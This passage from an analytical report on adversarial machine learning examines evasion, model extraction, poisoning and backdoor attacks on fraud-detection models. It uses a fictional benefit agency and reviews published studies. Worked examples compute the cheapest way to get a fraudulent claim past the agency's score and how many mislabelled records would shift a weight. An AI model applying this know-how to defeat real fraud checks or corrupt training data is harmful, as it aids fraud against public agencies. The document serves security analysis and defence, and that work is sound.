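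Vassilev and colleagues then list what an attacker may be able to do, and match each attack to the abilities it requires:

- Control of new inputs makes evasion possible. (They call this "testing data control", but they mean the cases a finished model receives, which for the agency are incoming claims.)
- Query access means that the attacker can submit cases and see the answers. Black-box evasion, model extraction and attempts to recover training data all use it, as do attacks that slow a model down with inputs that are costly to process.
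- Control of training data makes poisoning possible.
- Control of the model itself allows an attacker to change its learned numbers directly.
- Control of source code allows him to tamper with the training program or with a library it uses.

A sixth entry, "label limit", is a restriction rather than an ability. It applies to attackers who can add cases to the training data but cannot choose their labels. Backdoors usually need two of these abilities, because the attacker must plant the trigger during training and later present it in a new input.

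Filing one claim with the agency can give an attacker several of these abilities at once. The claimant controls part of a new input, and the decision letter is the response to a query. If investigators look into the claim and the agency later retrains its model, the claim also becomes training data, with a label that the investigators choose.

The guidance lists supply-chain attacks separately alongside the three goals, although they are a means of access that could serve any goal. In such an attack, a supplier delivers a model or component that already contains something malicious. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that makes a model less accurate on classes the attacker chooses by manipulating only the random numbers used in training. The buyer would find this hard to detect because training normally involves chance, so even an honest run does not produce an exactly predictable model.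 Vassilev and colleagues call protection against this kind of tampering a critical open problem.

Some published threat models leave suppliers out. Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues (2020), of the consulting firm Accenture, wrote about government models in *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models*. They assume that the adversary is a user of a finished model and conclude that he cannot poison it. The conclusion follows from the assumption, but the assumption does not hold for an agency that retrains its model on recent claims. They also note that the developer of a government model may be an outside contractor, but do not treat the contractor as a possible attacker.

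### What the attacker knows

An attacker's knowledge is separate from his ability. A fraudster may know that a wage record takes 2.5 points off his score but have no way to produce one.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its learned weights, its training data and any defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Grey-box attacks cover the many cases in between, such as when the attacker knows which features the agency uses but not their weights, or has data that resembles the agency's own.

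Writers use these labels loosely, so readers need to check what each paper means by them. In a 2020 study of banking fraud by Carminati and colleagues, the black-box attacker doesn't know the detection system, but he knows the stolen card's past transactions and has a data set similar to the bank's. Vassilev and colleagues use the term for an attacker who has minimal knowledge or none, but who may be able to query the model. An attack that works for the first attacker may fail for the second.

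Outputs also differ in how much they reveal. An agency employee who sees a score of 2.95 knows that the claim is 0.95 above the threshold. The agency tells the claimant by letter that it is reviewing his claim, and it would send the same letter if the score were 2.1 or 5.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, and say that people study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* assumes that the attacker has the training data. It acknowledges that this is generally unrealistic, but says a real attacker could use a substitute drawn from the same source. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues followed the computer security custom of overestimating the attacker when in doubt.

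### Are learned weights like a secret key?

The custom has a precedent from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher must remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. In the modern version, the attacker may know everything about the system except the key. Engineers dismissively call it "security by obscurity" when designers rely on keeping the workings secret.

The obvious way to apply this to a classifier is to publish the learning method and treat the learned weights as the secret key. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues assumed, as "standard security practice", that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. But they doubted that hiding the training data and the resulting classifier helps much, because an attacker usually already knows something about the problem. They listed the value of secrecy as an open question.

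A model's weights make a poor secret key. A good key is random, so knowing about the world does not help an attacker guess it. Learned weights reflect patterns in the world, and anyone who has worked in benefits could guess that shared addresses and recent changes of bank account look suspicious. A guess at the weights also doesn't have to be exactly right to be useful, as a guess at a key does.

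Suppose a fraudster guesses that the agency's weights are 1.8, 1.0, 1.2 and −2.0, when the true weights are 2.0, 0.8, 1.5 and −2.5. With his weights, the original fraudulent claim scores 4.88 and the version with the old bank account and an unshared address scores 1.08. The true scores are 4.95 and 1.35. If he also guesses a threshold near 2.0, he correctly predicts the outcome for both claims.

Stolen weights are also harder to replace than a stolen key. A key's owner can generate an unrelated new one in a moment, but an agency that retrains on the same records will get nearly the same weights again.

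*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* tries to close the gap by giving the classifier a secret key, which the four-feature score lacks. In this design, the attacker may know both the classification algorithm and the defence, but not the key.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) suggests that defenders could benefit from hiding whether their model has a defence. It studied attackers who build adversarial examples on a stand-in model and then try them on the real one. Both sides could choose a model with or without a defence. Across nine attacks and 181 models, the attackers did better when their choice matched the defender's. Dark Reading's *Adversarial Transferability and the Death of Security-by-Obscurity in the Age of AI*, an opinion piece in the security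 trade press, therefore goes too far in arguing that secrecy is meaningless as a way of defending AI systems. However, the study is evidence for only one particular secret, and the attacker has just two possible values to guess between.

Secrecy can therefore make an attack harder, but an agency shouldn't count on it to stop one. Relying on facts that a fraudster cannot change is safer. If the agency required a wage record for every claim, it could publish that rule and still stop everyone unable to forge a record. It would also turn away every honest claimant whose employer had filed late. Whether agencies may lawfully keep their models secret is a separate question.

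### How fraud differs from image recognition

Most research on evasion has used images, and its threat model fits fraud badly. In the standard experiment, the attacker can change every pixel and wants a change too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, one of whom works for the payments company Worldline, explain how payment cards differ. Their paper is a survey with no new experiments, and they found few earlier studies of attacks on fraud detection.

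A card fraudster can choose the amount and time of a purchase, but the model mostly uses features calculated from the card's history. If one feature compares each purchase with the card's average, a purchase of 200 euros is ordinary on a card that averages 180 euros but five times the average on a card that averages 40. The fraudster may not know which card he has. Other features depend on data that no customer can see, such as the number of recent frauds at the same payment terminal. Even if the fraudster works out which feature values would pass, there may be no purchase that produces them. The agency's address feature is similar, since a claimant may not know how many other people at his address have open claims.

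Attackers get feedback late, and it is hard to interpret. A bank may allow a payment and block the card days later, after an investigator has reviewed it, so an attacker can't conclude from an allowed payment that the fraud went undetected. The attacker also has to deceive a person, not just a model. How much human review protects the agency depends on which claims investigators see. If they review only claims that score 2.0 or more, they never see a false claim that scores 1.35.

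The attacker also has few attempts. Vassilev and colleagues describe fewer than 1,000 queries as a relatively small number for a black-box attack, but each query to a bank's model requires a stolen card. The card costs money and may be blocked after the attempt, and automatic checks limit how often the attacker can use it. Lunghi and colleagues observe that an attacker with unlimited cards could use each one once and avoid most of these difficulties. They call it an open question how many cards an attacker would need to be a realistic threat. The bank also keeps updating its model as customers' habits change, so what the attacker learned last month may no longer hold.

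The aim also differs, because a fraudster looks for the most profitable change that works, whereas an image attacker looks for the smallest. Suppose a fraudster whose claim scored 4.95 considers asking for 40% of the maximum benefit instead of 90%. Measured as a distance between feature values, this is a change of 0.5, compared with 1 for keeping his old bank account instead of using a new one. But asking for less would cost him more than half the money and lower his score by only 0.75, while keeping the old account would lower it by 2.0 and might cost him nothing. He also doesn't need to stay close to his original claim, because nobody else has seen it. The constraint is feasibility, meaning that he must be able to make the change in the real world and still profit from the fraud.

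Lunghi and colleagues conclude that evasion is the main danger in card fraud and that poisoning is very difficult, because the model trains on so many transactions that even many fraudsters together could hardly add enough to affect it. They add that frequent retraining may weaken this protection by giving recent data more weight. A benefit agency is also less protected because it has less training data. If the fictional agency learns from 2,000 investigated claims, 100 false ones make up 5% of its training data, while 100 transactions would be a negligible share of a card processor's.

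They also see a danger in overestimating the attacker, since defences usually make a model less accurate. If the threat is small, the defender gets more false alarms and misses more ordinary frauds in return for little protection. This conflicts less than it may seem to with Barreno and colleagues' advice to err on the side of overestimating. Assuming a very knowledgeable attacker in a test does little harm, because accuracy suffers only if the agency then changes its model to withstand him.

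### Four attackers and one agency

The fictional agency could face at least four kinds of attacker. The provider in the table is a firm that files claims for 600 clients.

| Attacker | Goal | Knowledge | What the attacker can change | Class of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside ring | Payment for false claims (integrity) | Black-box: which claims the agency paid, often weeks later | Bank account, address and amount on its own claims, but no wage records | Evasion |
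| Corrupt investigator | Safe passage for an accomplice's future claims (integrity) | Grey-box: features, scores and past decisions | Labels on the cases he investigates | Targeted poisoning |
| Dishonest provider | First the model's rules (privacy), then payment for padded claims (integrity) | Black-box at first, with hundreds of decisions to compare | Details on many claims, spread over time | Model extraction, then evasion |
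| Supplier of the model | A hidden way to get chosen claims paid (integrity) | White-box: everything | Weights, training data and code before delivery | Supply-chain attack, such as a backdoor |

The provider and the ring both submit claims through the ordinary process, but the limits that Lunghi and colleagues describe hardly apply to the provider. It has a legitimate reason to file many claims and loses nothing when the agency flags one of its honest clients. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which a malicious broker keeps querying a government loan model until he learns its risk thresholds.

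The investigator's false labels affect the model only if the agency retrains it on them. If he closes his accomplice's case after the model has flagged it, that is ordinary corruption, and the model has worked correctly. He could do more harm by giving the ring the model's four weights and threshold than by mislabelling cases. The ring's attack would then change from black-box to white-box, and it would no longer have to use up identities to find out what passes.

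The supplier can change the model the most and is the hardest attacker to test for. Agency staff can imitate the ring by altering old fraudulent claims and scoring them on a copy of the model. That test would probably miss a backdoor, because the altered claims are unlikely to contain a trigger that only the supplier knows.

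## Evasion: changing the input to a finished model

A fraudster facing a finished model needs a claim that the model will pass, that he can file, and that pays him more than the changes cost. In the spam game of 2004, the spammer looks for the least expensive changes that get a message past the filter. The same calculation works for the fictional agency once each change has a price.

### The cheapest change that works

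Let *x* be the original claim, *x′* an altered version, *c*(*x*, *x′*) the cost of the alteration to the fraudster, and *F*(*x*) the set of claims he could really file. His problem is to

minimise *c*(*x*, *x′*) over all *x′* in *F*(*x*), subject to score(*x′*) < 2.0

The agency's example of a fraudulent claim has the features (1, 2, 0.9, 0) and scores 4.95, so the fraudster must lower the score by more than 2.95 points. Suppose it costs him 3 to do without the new bank account, 1 to get rid of each other open claim at his address, and 1.5 for every tenth of the maximum benefit he gives up. These costs are in the same units as the benefit, so his claim for 90% of the maximum is worth 9 × 1.5 = 13.5.

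| Change to the claim | Cost | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.95 | Flagged |
| Both shared addresses removed | 2 | 3.35 | Flagged |
| Old account | 3 | 2.95 | Flagged |
| Old account, one shared address removed | 4 | 2.15 | Flagged |
| Old account, both shared addresses removed | 5 | 1.35 | Passed |
| Old account, one shared address removed, 70% of the maximum | 7 | 1.85 | Passed |
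| Old account, 20% of the maximum | 13.5 | 1.90 | Passed |

The cheapest change that works costs 5 and leaves a score of 1.35. He has to give up the new account, because it adds 2.0 points and with it the agency would flag even a claim for no money from an unshared address. He then still has to remove a little more than 0.95 points. Each unit he spends on addresses removes 0.8 points, while each unit of lost benefit removes only 0.1. So he removes both shared addresses, still asks for 90%, and comes out 8.5 ahead if the agency pays.

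The wage record would help him more than any other single change, since it takes off 2.5 points. But the agency reads it from the employer's filing, so nothing he writes on his own form can change it. In the notation above, every claim in *F*(*x*) has *w* = 0. He might find an employer willing to file a false record, but persuading someone else to risk prosecution is much harder than filling in a form differently.

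A real agency would have to guess at these costs, but Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that it needs only a lower bound. A model that withstands an attacker whose changes are cheap also withstands one who has to pay more for the same changes.

The first papers on evasion looked for the change that cost the attacker least. After the image results of 2013, most researchers limited how far the altered input could be from the original. Kireev and colleagues return to costs and describe two kinds of attacker: one who accepts any change within a fixed budget, and one who attacks only if the gain exceeds the cost by a large enough margin.

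A second fraudster has the same new account and shared addresses but claims only 20% of the maximum. His claim scores 3.9. Going back to his old account would lower the score to 1.9 but cost him 3, which is all the claim is worth, so he has no reason to do it. A test that gave every attacker a budget of 5 would count both fraudsters as equally dangerous. Kireev and colleagues found that defences that assume equal budgets can leave a model weaker against attackers who care about profit.

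### Following the gradient

The fraudster's claim has only 60 possible versions (two account states, three address counts and ten amounts), so he could check them all. If a model used 20 features with ten possible values each, there would be 10²⁰ versions, too many to check, and he would need some way to tell which changes are worth trying.

The gradient provides this. It lists how fast the score rises as each feature rises, and for the agency's model it is simply the four weights:

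gradient of the score = (2.0, 0.8, 1.5, −2.5)

To lower the score, the attacker reduces features with a positive entry in the gradient and raises features with a negative one. The agency's score is a weighted sum of features, so its gradient is the same for every claim. A neural network's gradient changes from case to case, but an attacker who has the network can compute it with the method developers use in training. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the case to increase the loss, which training reduces by adjusting the weights.

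Biggio and colleagues used the gradient in this way in 2013, in one of the first such attacks, against detectors of malicious PDF files and other targets. They allowed the attacker to add items to a file but not to remove any, since removing one could break the file. Later that year, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. Each picture needed its own fairly slow search.

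Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reduced this search to a single step in work that they posted in 2014 and presented at a conference in 2015. In their best-known example, a network labelled a picture of a panda a gibbon after a change that people could not see. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, is

*x′* = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇ₓ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

Here ∇ₓ *L* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and *ε* is the size of the change. The sign function keeps only the direction for each feature, +1 or −1 (or 0 if the feature has no effect), so every feature that has an effect moves by *ε* in the direction that increases the loss.

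For the fraudulent claim, the loss grows as the score falls, so the directions are (−1, −1, −1, +1). With *ε* = 0.5, the claim becomes (0.5, 1.5, 0.4, 0.5) and its score falls by 0.5 × (2.0 + 0.8 + 1.5 + 2.5) = 3.4 points to 1.55. The model would pass this claim, but nobody could file it, because the values for a changed account (0.5), other claims at the address (1.5) and a wage record (0.5) must be whole numbers.

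The same step works much better on images, because pixel values can change by small amounts and the effects add up. In an image of 3,072 numbers with an average slope of only 0.1, changing each number by 0.01 shifts the score by about 3.07, more than the 2.95 points the fraudster needs.

If the gradient changes along the way, one large step may overshoot. The many-step attack that Mądry and colleagues recommend, projected gradient descent, takes smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each one:

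*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + *α* × sign(∇ₓ *L*(*θ*, *x*ₜ, *y*)) )

The step size is *α*, and Π stands for projection, which replaces a result outside the allowed set *S* with the nearest point inside it. In most image experiments, *S* is a small box around the original picture. For the agency, *S* would be *F*(*x*), the claims the fraudster could file, so the projection would return the wage record to 0 after every step. The extra steps would not find a better direction, since a linear score has the same gradient everywhere.

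Many fraud models have no useful gradient. Rotterdam's model combined decision trees, and a tree's score stays constant until a feature crosses a cut-off, then jumps. An attacker can get around this by querying the model or by attacking a different model first.

### Attacking with only the model's answers

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a systematic review by Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), divides black-box attacks into query attacks, transfer attacks and mixtures of the two.

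In a query attack, the attacker submits cases to the real model and uses its answers to improve the next attempt. If he sees scores, he can estimate the gradient without knowing anything about the inside of the model. An attack called ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation) changes one feature slightly in each direction and compares the results:

slope of feature *i* ≈ [ score(*x* + *h* in feature *i*) − score(*x* − *h* in feature *i*) ] / 2*h*

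Measuring every slope once this way takes eight queries for the agency's model and would take 630 for a model with 315 inputs, like Rotterdam's. The method also works only if small changes to the inputs change the score, and in a single decision tree they often don't.

An attacker who sees only the model's decisions can use Boundary Attack. It starts from a case that the model passes and moves it towards the case the attacker wanted to submit, keeping only the steps after which the model still passes it. HopSkipJump, a later attack, needs fewer queries. It tries several small random changes near the boundary between the two decisions and uses the ones that pass to estimate which way to move. Researchers designed both attacks for image classifiers that return decisions immediately and accept unlimited queries, whereas a claimant has to file a claim for each query and wait for a letter with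 the decision.

A transfer attack avoids most of these queries. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, finds an altered case that fools it, and submits that case to the real model. Szegedy and colleagues had noticed that many of their altered pictures also fooled networks trained on different pictures. Models that learn the same task from similar data tend to divide the cases in similar places. (An attacker can also train the substitute on the real model's answers, which is a form of model extraction.)

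The fraudster who guessed the agency's weights as 1.8, 1.0, 1.2 and −2.0 has in effect built a substitute. Suppose he can go back to his old account but remove only one of the two shared addresses. If he asks for 80% of the maximum, the claim scores 1.0 + 0.96 = 1.96 on his substitute, so he expects it to pass, but its true score is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.0 and the agency flags it. At 70%, the claim would have passed on both his substitute and the agency's model. An attacker who relies on a substitute therefore has to aim some way below the threshold, so he gets less money from each claim.

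Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only 15 of the 53 studies they reviewed tested whether attacks transfer from one model to another. The success rates in the other studies apply only to the model the attack was built on.

### Why records are harder to alter than pictures

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that most methods and benchmarks still focus on images. In fraud detection, however, a claim is a row in a table, and each entry means something different. Dyrmishi and colleagues sort the resulting constraints on changing a row into three groups.

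Some features are fixed, such as a date of birth, or out of the attacker's reach, such as the agency's wage record. Others can take only certain values. The number of other claims at a claimant's address must be a whole number, and there is no value between "employed" and "retired". Still others have to agree with each other. A form may require that total debt equal the mortgage plus the credit card balance, so anyone who changes one of the three must change another.

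Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, correct the record every time an image attack changes it, then continue the search from the corrected record. A yes-or-no entry becomes 0 if it is 0.5 or less and 1 otherwise, and a count becomes the nearest whole number. Correcting only the final result can undo the attack. The one-step attack's impossible claim, (0.5, 1.5, 0.4, 0.5), would become (0, 2, 0.4, 0) and score 2.2, so the agency would flag it.

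Entries that have to agree need more work. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) uses an attack called CaFA, which looks for a change *δ* that meets three conditions:

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, *x* + *δ* satisfies the rules *T*, and cost(*δ*) ≤ *ε*

CaFA first extracts the rules *T* from the data, for example that two entries never occur together. It then alters the record with a version of projected gradient descent adapted to tables, and uses a logic solver to make the record satisfy the rules again. But rules learned from past records only guarantee that the result looks like a possible record. Many honest claims in the agency's files have a wage record, so a fraudulent claim with one would satisfy every such rule, even though the fraudster has no way to produce the wage record.

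Of the 53 studies in the review, 44 considered feasibility in some form, but only 13 dealt with all three groups of constraints. Some studies instead trained a generative model, a program that produces new records resembling old ones, and assumed its output would meet the constraints. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a test in which up to 99% of such records violated them.

Some entries also cost more to change than others, and image attacks have no good way to express this. Kireev and colleagues give the example of a payment model that uses the amount and the device. A change from 200 dollars to 201 is small by any measure, but there is no sensible way to measure the distance between an Android phone and an iPhone. Even so, 34 of the 53 studies used the standard mathematical distances as part of the attack's objective.

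Researchers disagree about whether the altered record must keep its true label. Dyrmishi and colleagues list this among the practical requirements, and give the example of a loan applicant whose status changes from "employed" to "unemployed", after which a rejection may be correct. Kireev and colleagues reject the requirement, because an attacker who gets what he wants at a price he can afford is a threat even if the true label changes. For a benefit agency, some version of the requirement seems necessary. Without it, a fraudster who lowers his claim to the amount he is entitled to, and so gets it past the model, would count as evading the model even though he has stopped committing fraud.

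These constraints don't make attacks on tabular data hard to compute. Of the 19 gradient attacks in the review, 13 were image attacks with constraints added, and Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that small adaptations may be enough in many situations. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) reports that making Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump respect the structure of the data added little to their running time. The constraints protect an agency by leaving fewer claims that a fraudster could file. That protection depends on the features he can't change, and the four-feature model has only one.

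### Loans treated as fraud

Only five of the 53 studies were about finance. One of the most cited of these, by Cartella and colleagues (2021), includes a test on a system in commercial use, which is rare.

The published experiments used a public collection of 1,000 German loan applications, of which the lender had accepted 700 and rejected 300. Cartella and colleagues treated the rejected applications as frauds. They trained XGBoost, a widely used method that builds decision trees one after another, and set the threshold for flagging an application at 0.192. The model then flagged 91% of the rejected applications in the test data, but more than half of the applications it flagged had been accepted.

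Cartella and colleagues attacked the model with ZOO, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. All three failed every time when run unmodified from a standard software library. The library was set to a threshold of 0.5, so the attacks stopped as soon as the score fell below that, even though the model still flagged the application. With the right threshold, all three succeeded every time, but 87% of the values that HopSkipJump produced were impossible. After the researchers added their correction rules and barred changes to four features, including age and credit history, the success rate was still 100%.

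They also steered the attacks toward changing entries that a human investigator would be less likely to check. For Boundary Attack, this reduced the number of altered entries of the kind investigators check from 592 to 214. In one case, changing only the recorded status of the applicant's checking account lowered the score from 0.275 to 0.127.

This attacker has several advantages over a real one. He has the training data and can query the model without limit. He can also freely change the status of a checking account, which a lender may be able to verify. Separately, a risky loan application is not necessarily fraudulent, since an honest applicant may be unlikely to repay.

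For the commercial test, Cartella and colleagues used a substitute model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a system in use. The system gave 35 of them a lower score than the originals and accepted six (13.6%) automatically. With so few cases, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. For confidentiality, they don't say what the system does or whether it had flagged all 44 originals. Still, the drop from 100% success against the substitute model to 13.6% gives some idea of how much less effective an attack can be against a model the attacker can't consult.

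### Learning from blocked cards

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, assume the attacker has much less information. They divide the features of a card payment into those the attacker controls (such as the amount), those he knows but cannot change, and those he does not know (such as the card's history). He has no training data and no original payment to alter. He uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward. The reward is 1 when the system accepts a payment and 0 when it blocks it.

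They tested the attack on artificial card payments, on a public set of about 250,000 real payments from September 2013, and on purely mathematical data. The targets were a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a neural network. Each worked alongside a simple rule that rejected extreme values. On the artificial payments, the attack had these average success rates:

| Target and features out of the fraudster's reach | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
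|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, none | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest, card and terminal history | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network, none | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network, card and terminal history | 80% | 93% | 97% |

The second and fourth rows are closest to real card fraud, since a thief rarely knows the history of a stolen card or of the shop's terminal. On ordinary test data, the two models missed 18% and 19% of fraud. Under attack, the random forest missed 28% and the neural network 97%. An agency comparing the models only on ordinary test data could not have known that the random forest would withstand the attack much better.

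The difference was smaller on the real payments. When the fraudster controlled only a quarter of the features and did not know half of them, he still averaged 64% against the random forest over 4,000 attempts. But the publishers of that data had mixed the original features together to protect customers, so nobody can tell which ones a fraudster would control, and Lunghi and colleagues chose them at random.

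The attack requires little knowledge but many attempts. At 24% success, the first 300 attempts would leave the fraudster with 72 accepted payments and 228 blocked ones, and in this threat model a blocked payment can mean a blocked card. He also gets a clear result after each attempt, which a real bank's delayed checks would often prevent. The fraud detection model stays the same through all 4,000 attempts. The reward doesn't depend on the amount, so a successful payment of one euro counts as much as one of a thousand.

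Lunghi and colleagues used the same attack settings on all the data and did not tune them to any of it, so they regard the results as a lower bound on what the method can do.

A benefit fraudster would find it even harder to make thousands of attempts, because he needs an identity for each claim and may wait weeks for an answer. The dishonest provider with 600 clients could make more attempts, but he would barely get past the first stage of this experiment.

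### A public formula

A listed American company that wants to deceive investors can look up one of the best-known tests for manipulated accounts, whereas attackers usually have to guess at the model. The test, called the M-score, adds up eight weighted ratios from a company's annual reports, much as the fictional agency adds up its four features. A score above −1.78 suggests manipulation.

*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that wants to report higher earnings per share and a lower M-score in the same year. The two goals conflict, since inflating earnings tends to raise the M-score. The accounts also have to balance, so changing one entry changes others. Working with accountants and a lawyer, the researchers restricted the attack to kinds of change known from real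 frauds and limited the change in each entry to between 5% and 40%.

The data covered 402 companies with confirmed fraud and 979 annual reports. Ordinary gradient attacks achieved both goals in less than 4% of the years when they aimed at the average of the two, and in 9% to 13% when they aimed at earnings alone. The new attack gives more weight at each step to whichever goal is further behind. It achieved both goals in 49% to 66% of the years, depending on how large a change the limit allowed.

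The abstract reports earnings inflated by 100–200% in about half of the cases, but in the main results the average increase was between 33% and 58%, and the M-score fell by 9% to 16%. Raff and colleagues calculate these percentages by dividing each change by the average size of the old and new values, so a rise from 1 to 3 counts as 100%. A loss that becomes a profit of any size counts as 200%, the maximum.

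"Success" here means that earnings rose and the M-score fell by any amount, even if the score stayed above −1.78. A company that scores −1.0 and lowers its score by 15% on this scale ends up at about −1.16, which still points to manipulation.

The assumption that the attacker knows the model is realistic here, because the company can calculate its own score without asking anyone. The experiment leaves out the auditor, however. Raff and colleagues state that their method does not help a company pass an audit, and that journalists and investors' meetings also expose fraud. They consider a success rate of 66% low compared with attacks on neural networks, and attribute this mainly to the small number of ratios, which leaves the attacker less to change. A public agency with a short list of well-chosen features might get some of the same benefit if people verify the entries behind them.

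### The 99% attack on insurance claims

In *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, Pang and Li (2025) report a 99% attack success rate against both XGBoost and a neural network, well above Raff and colleagues' 66%. Their attacker saw only the model's output.

Pang and Li used a public set of 1,000 insurance records with 38 features. The records look like car insurance claims, although the paper's title mentions medical insurance. The features that mattered most to the models included "incident_severity" and "vehicle_claim". Pang and Li trained a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into records, and rewarded it when a substitute model misclassified those records.

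The 99% figure is hard to interpret. The generator produces a record from scratch rather than altering a fraudulent claim, and the attack succeeds if the model calls the record legitimate. Since no accident or claimant lies behind the record, nothing could make it fraudulent. A generator that had learned to imitate honest claims would do just as well. Pang and Li also did not check whether the entries were consistent with one another, whether anyone could file them, or whether the insurer would pay.

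Their own comparison with random changes raises another doubt. At the largest change they report in detail, three gradient attacks reduced the neural network's accuracy from 75% to between 29.4% and 29.7%. Random changes, repeated until one worked, reduced it to 29.5%. If random changes do as much damage as the gradient, the results reflect the size of the changes more than the skill of the attack. Of the four studies, this one is the weakest evidence about what a fraudster could do.

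### What work from 2026 adds

*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes a proper comparison with random changes by testing random noise of the same size alongside each attack. The study attacked XGBoost and two tabular foundation models through substitute models whose predictions matched those of their targets in about 98–99% of cases. Tabular foundation models are large models that are trained in advance on many tables and can classify new records after being shown some labelled examples.

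On one set of network traffic data, the attack got past XGBoost 64.7% of the time at the largest setting, while noise got past it 26.1% of the time. The difference of about 39 percentage points comes from knowing which direction to change the input. On another set of traffic data, noise fooled TabICL, one of the foundation models, nearly as often as the attack did at the larger settings, so a high success rate there mostly reflects the model's sensitivity to any change. The same comparison would probably have lowered some of the headline figures in the earlier fraud studies.

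The study let the attacker change every feature the model used, and it acknowledges that its results do not show that real network traffic could produce the altered records. *FraudBench* (2026), a set of tests for financial fraud models, similarly holds that an attack must do more than change a prediction to count as successful. These papers confirm that ordinary models for tabular data, including the tree-based models that fraud teams use, are far more vulnerable to small changes in certain directions than to random changes. They do not measure how many of those changes could be made by someone who can only fill in an agency's form.

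## Poisoning and backdoors: corrupting what the model learns from

Someone who evades the agency's model takes its four weights as given and looks for a claim that will get through, while a poisoner tries to change the weights. The poisoner usually can't edit them directly, but the agency learned them from past claims and will learn new weights when it retrains, so he tampers with the training claims or their labels.

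His problem has two levels, because it contains the agency's own training. Let *C* be the clean records and *P* the records he adds or alters. He chooses *P* to

maximise *A*(*θ*ₚ) − cost(*P*), where *θ*ₚ is the *θ* that minimises the total of *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) over *C* and *P* together

As before, *θ* stands for the learned numbers and *L* for the loss. *A* is the attacker's gain from the resulting model. The agency solves the inner problem each time it retrains, without knowing that some of the records are the attacker's. To find the best *P*, he has to predict the result of that training for every *P* he considers. Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks may require white-box access to the model and its training data. An attacker without that access can develop his poison on a substitute model and hope that it transfers to the agency's.

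### What the poisoner wants, and who sets the labels

Indiscriminate poisoning makes a model worse on all kinds of cases until it is useless. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, was of this type. Perdisci and colleagues fed misleading network traffic to a program that was learning to recognise computer worms. Nelson and colleagues later attacked spam filters with training messages containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate messages.

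In 2012, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov treated poisoning as a two-level problem for support vector machines, which are classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible gap. They looked for the training points that would most increase the model's hinge loss, a penalty for cases that fall on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Vassilev and colleagues say defenders can usually detect indiscriminate poisoning from standard performance measures, because it does so much damage.

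Targeted poisoning is harder to detect because it changes the model's answer on only a few chosen cases, such as a future claim by a corrupt investigator's cousin, and barely changes overall accuracy.

A backdoor makes a model err only when a chosen trigger is present. Ordinary test data does not contain the trigger, so the model passes its tests. Two papers introduced the idea in 2017. In the BadNets attack, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabeled them as a class of their choice. The trained network then put any image with the patch into that class. Chen and colleagues instead blended the trigger into the training data. Wenger and colleagues later used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition.

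The fictional agency's fraud score is too simple to contain a backdoor of this kind. It adds up weighted features, so a claim for 37% of the maximum always scores between otherwise identical claims for 36% and 38%. A model built from decision trees could learn an exception for exactly 37%.

Attacks also differ in who sets the labels. In label flipping, the attacker mislabels training cases, while in clean-label poisoning he supplies cases that someone else labels. Despite the name, clean labels may still be wrong if the person or program assigning them makes a mistake. Of the two methods, an outside ring can use only clean-label poisoning against the benefit agency, because the agency decides which claims count as fraudulent. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned cases, but Vassilev and colleagues consider the clean-label threat model more realistic.

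### The price of moving one weight

A small calculation shows how much poisoned data the agency's model could withstand. It assumes that the model uses only one feature, whether the bank account was changed, and learns from 10,000 past claims. Of these, 200 of the 1,000 claims with a changed account were fraudulent, as were 180 of the other 9,000.

The odds of fraud are the number of fraudulent claims divided by the number of legitimate ones, which gives 200/800 = 0.25 with a changed account and 180/8,820 = 0.0204 without. Logistic regression, a standard way to learn a score that adds up weighted features, sets the weight to the logarithm of the ratio between these odds:

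weight = ln(0.25 / 0.0204) = ln(12.25) ≈ 2.5

(The fraud score used so far gives the feature 2.0 points. A model fitted to four features at once will usually give each a different weight from the one it would get alone.)

Now suppose a fraud ring gets 1,000 false claims with changed accounts into the records, and the agency labels them all legitimate. The odds of fraud for claims with changed accounts fall to 200/1,800, and the weight falls to about 1.7. The model's estimate of the risk of fraud in such a claim falls from 20% to 10%.

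To erase the weight, the ring has to make changed accounts look no worse than unchanged ones:

200 / (800 + *m*) = 180 / 8,820, so *m* = 9,000

More generally, lowering the weight by *k* takes

*m* = 800 × (e^*k* − 1)

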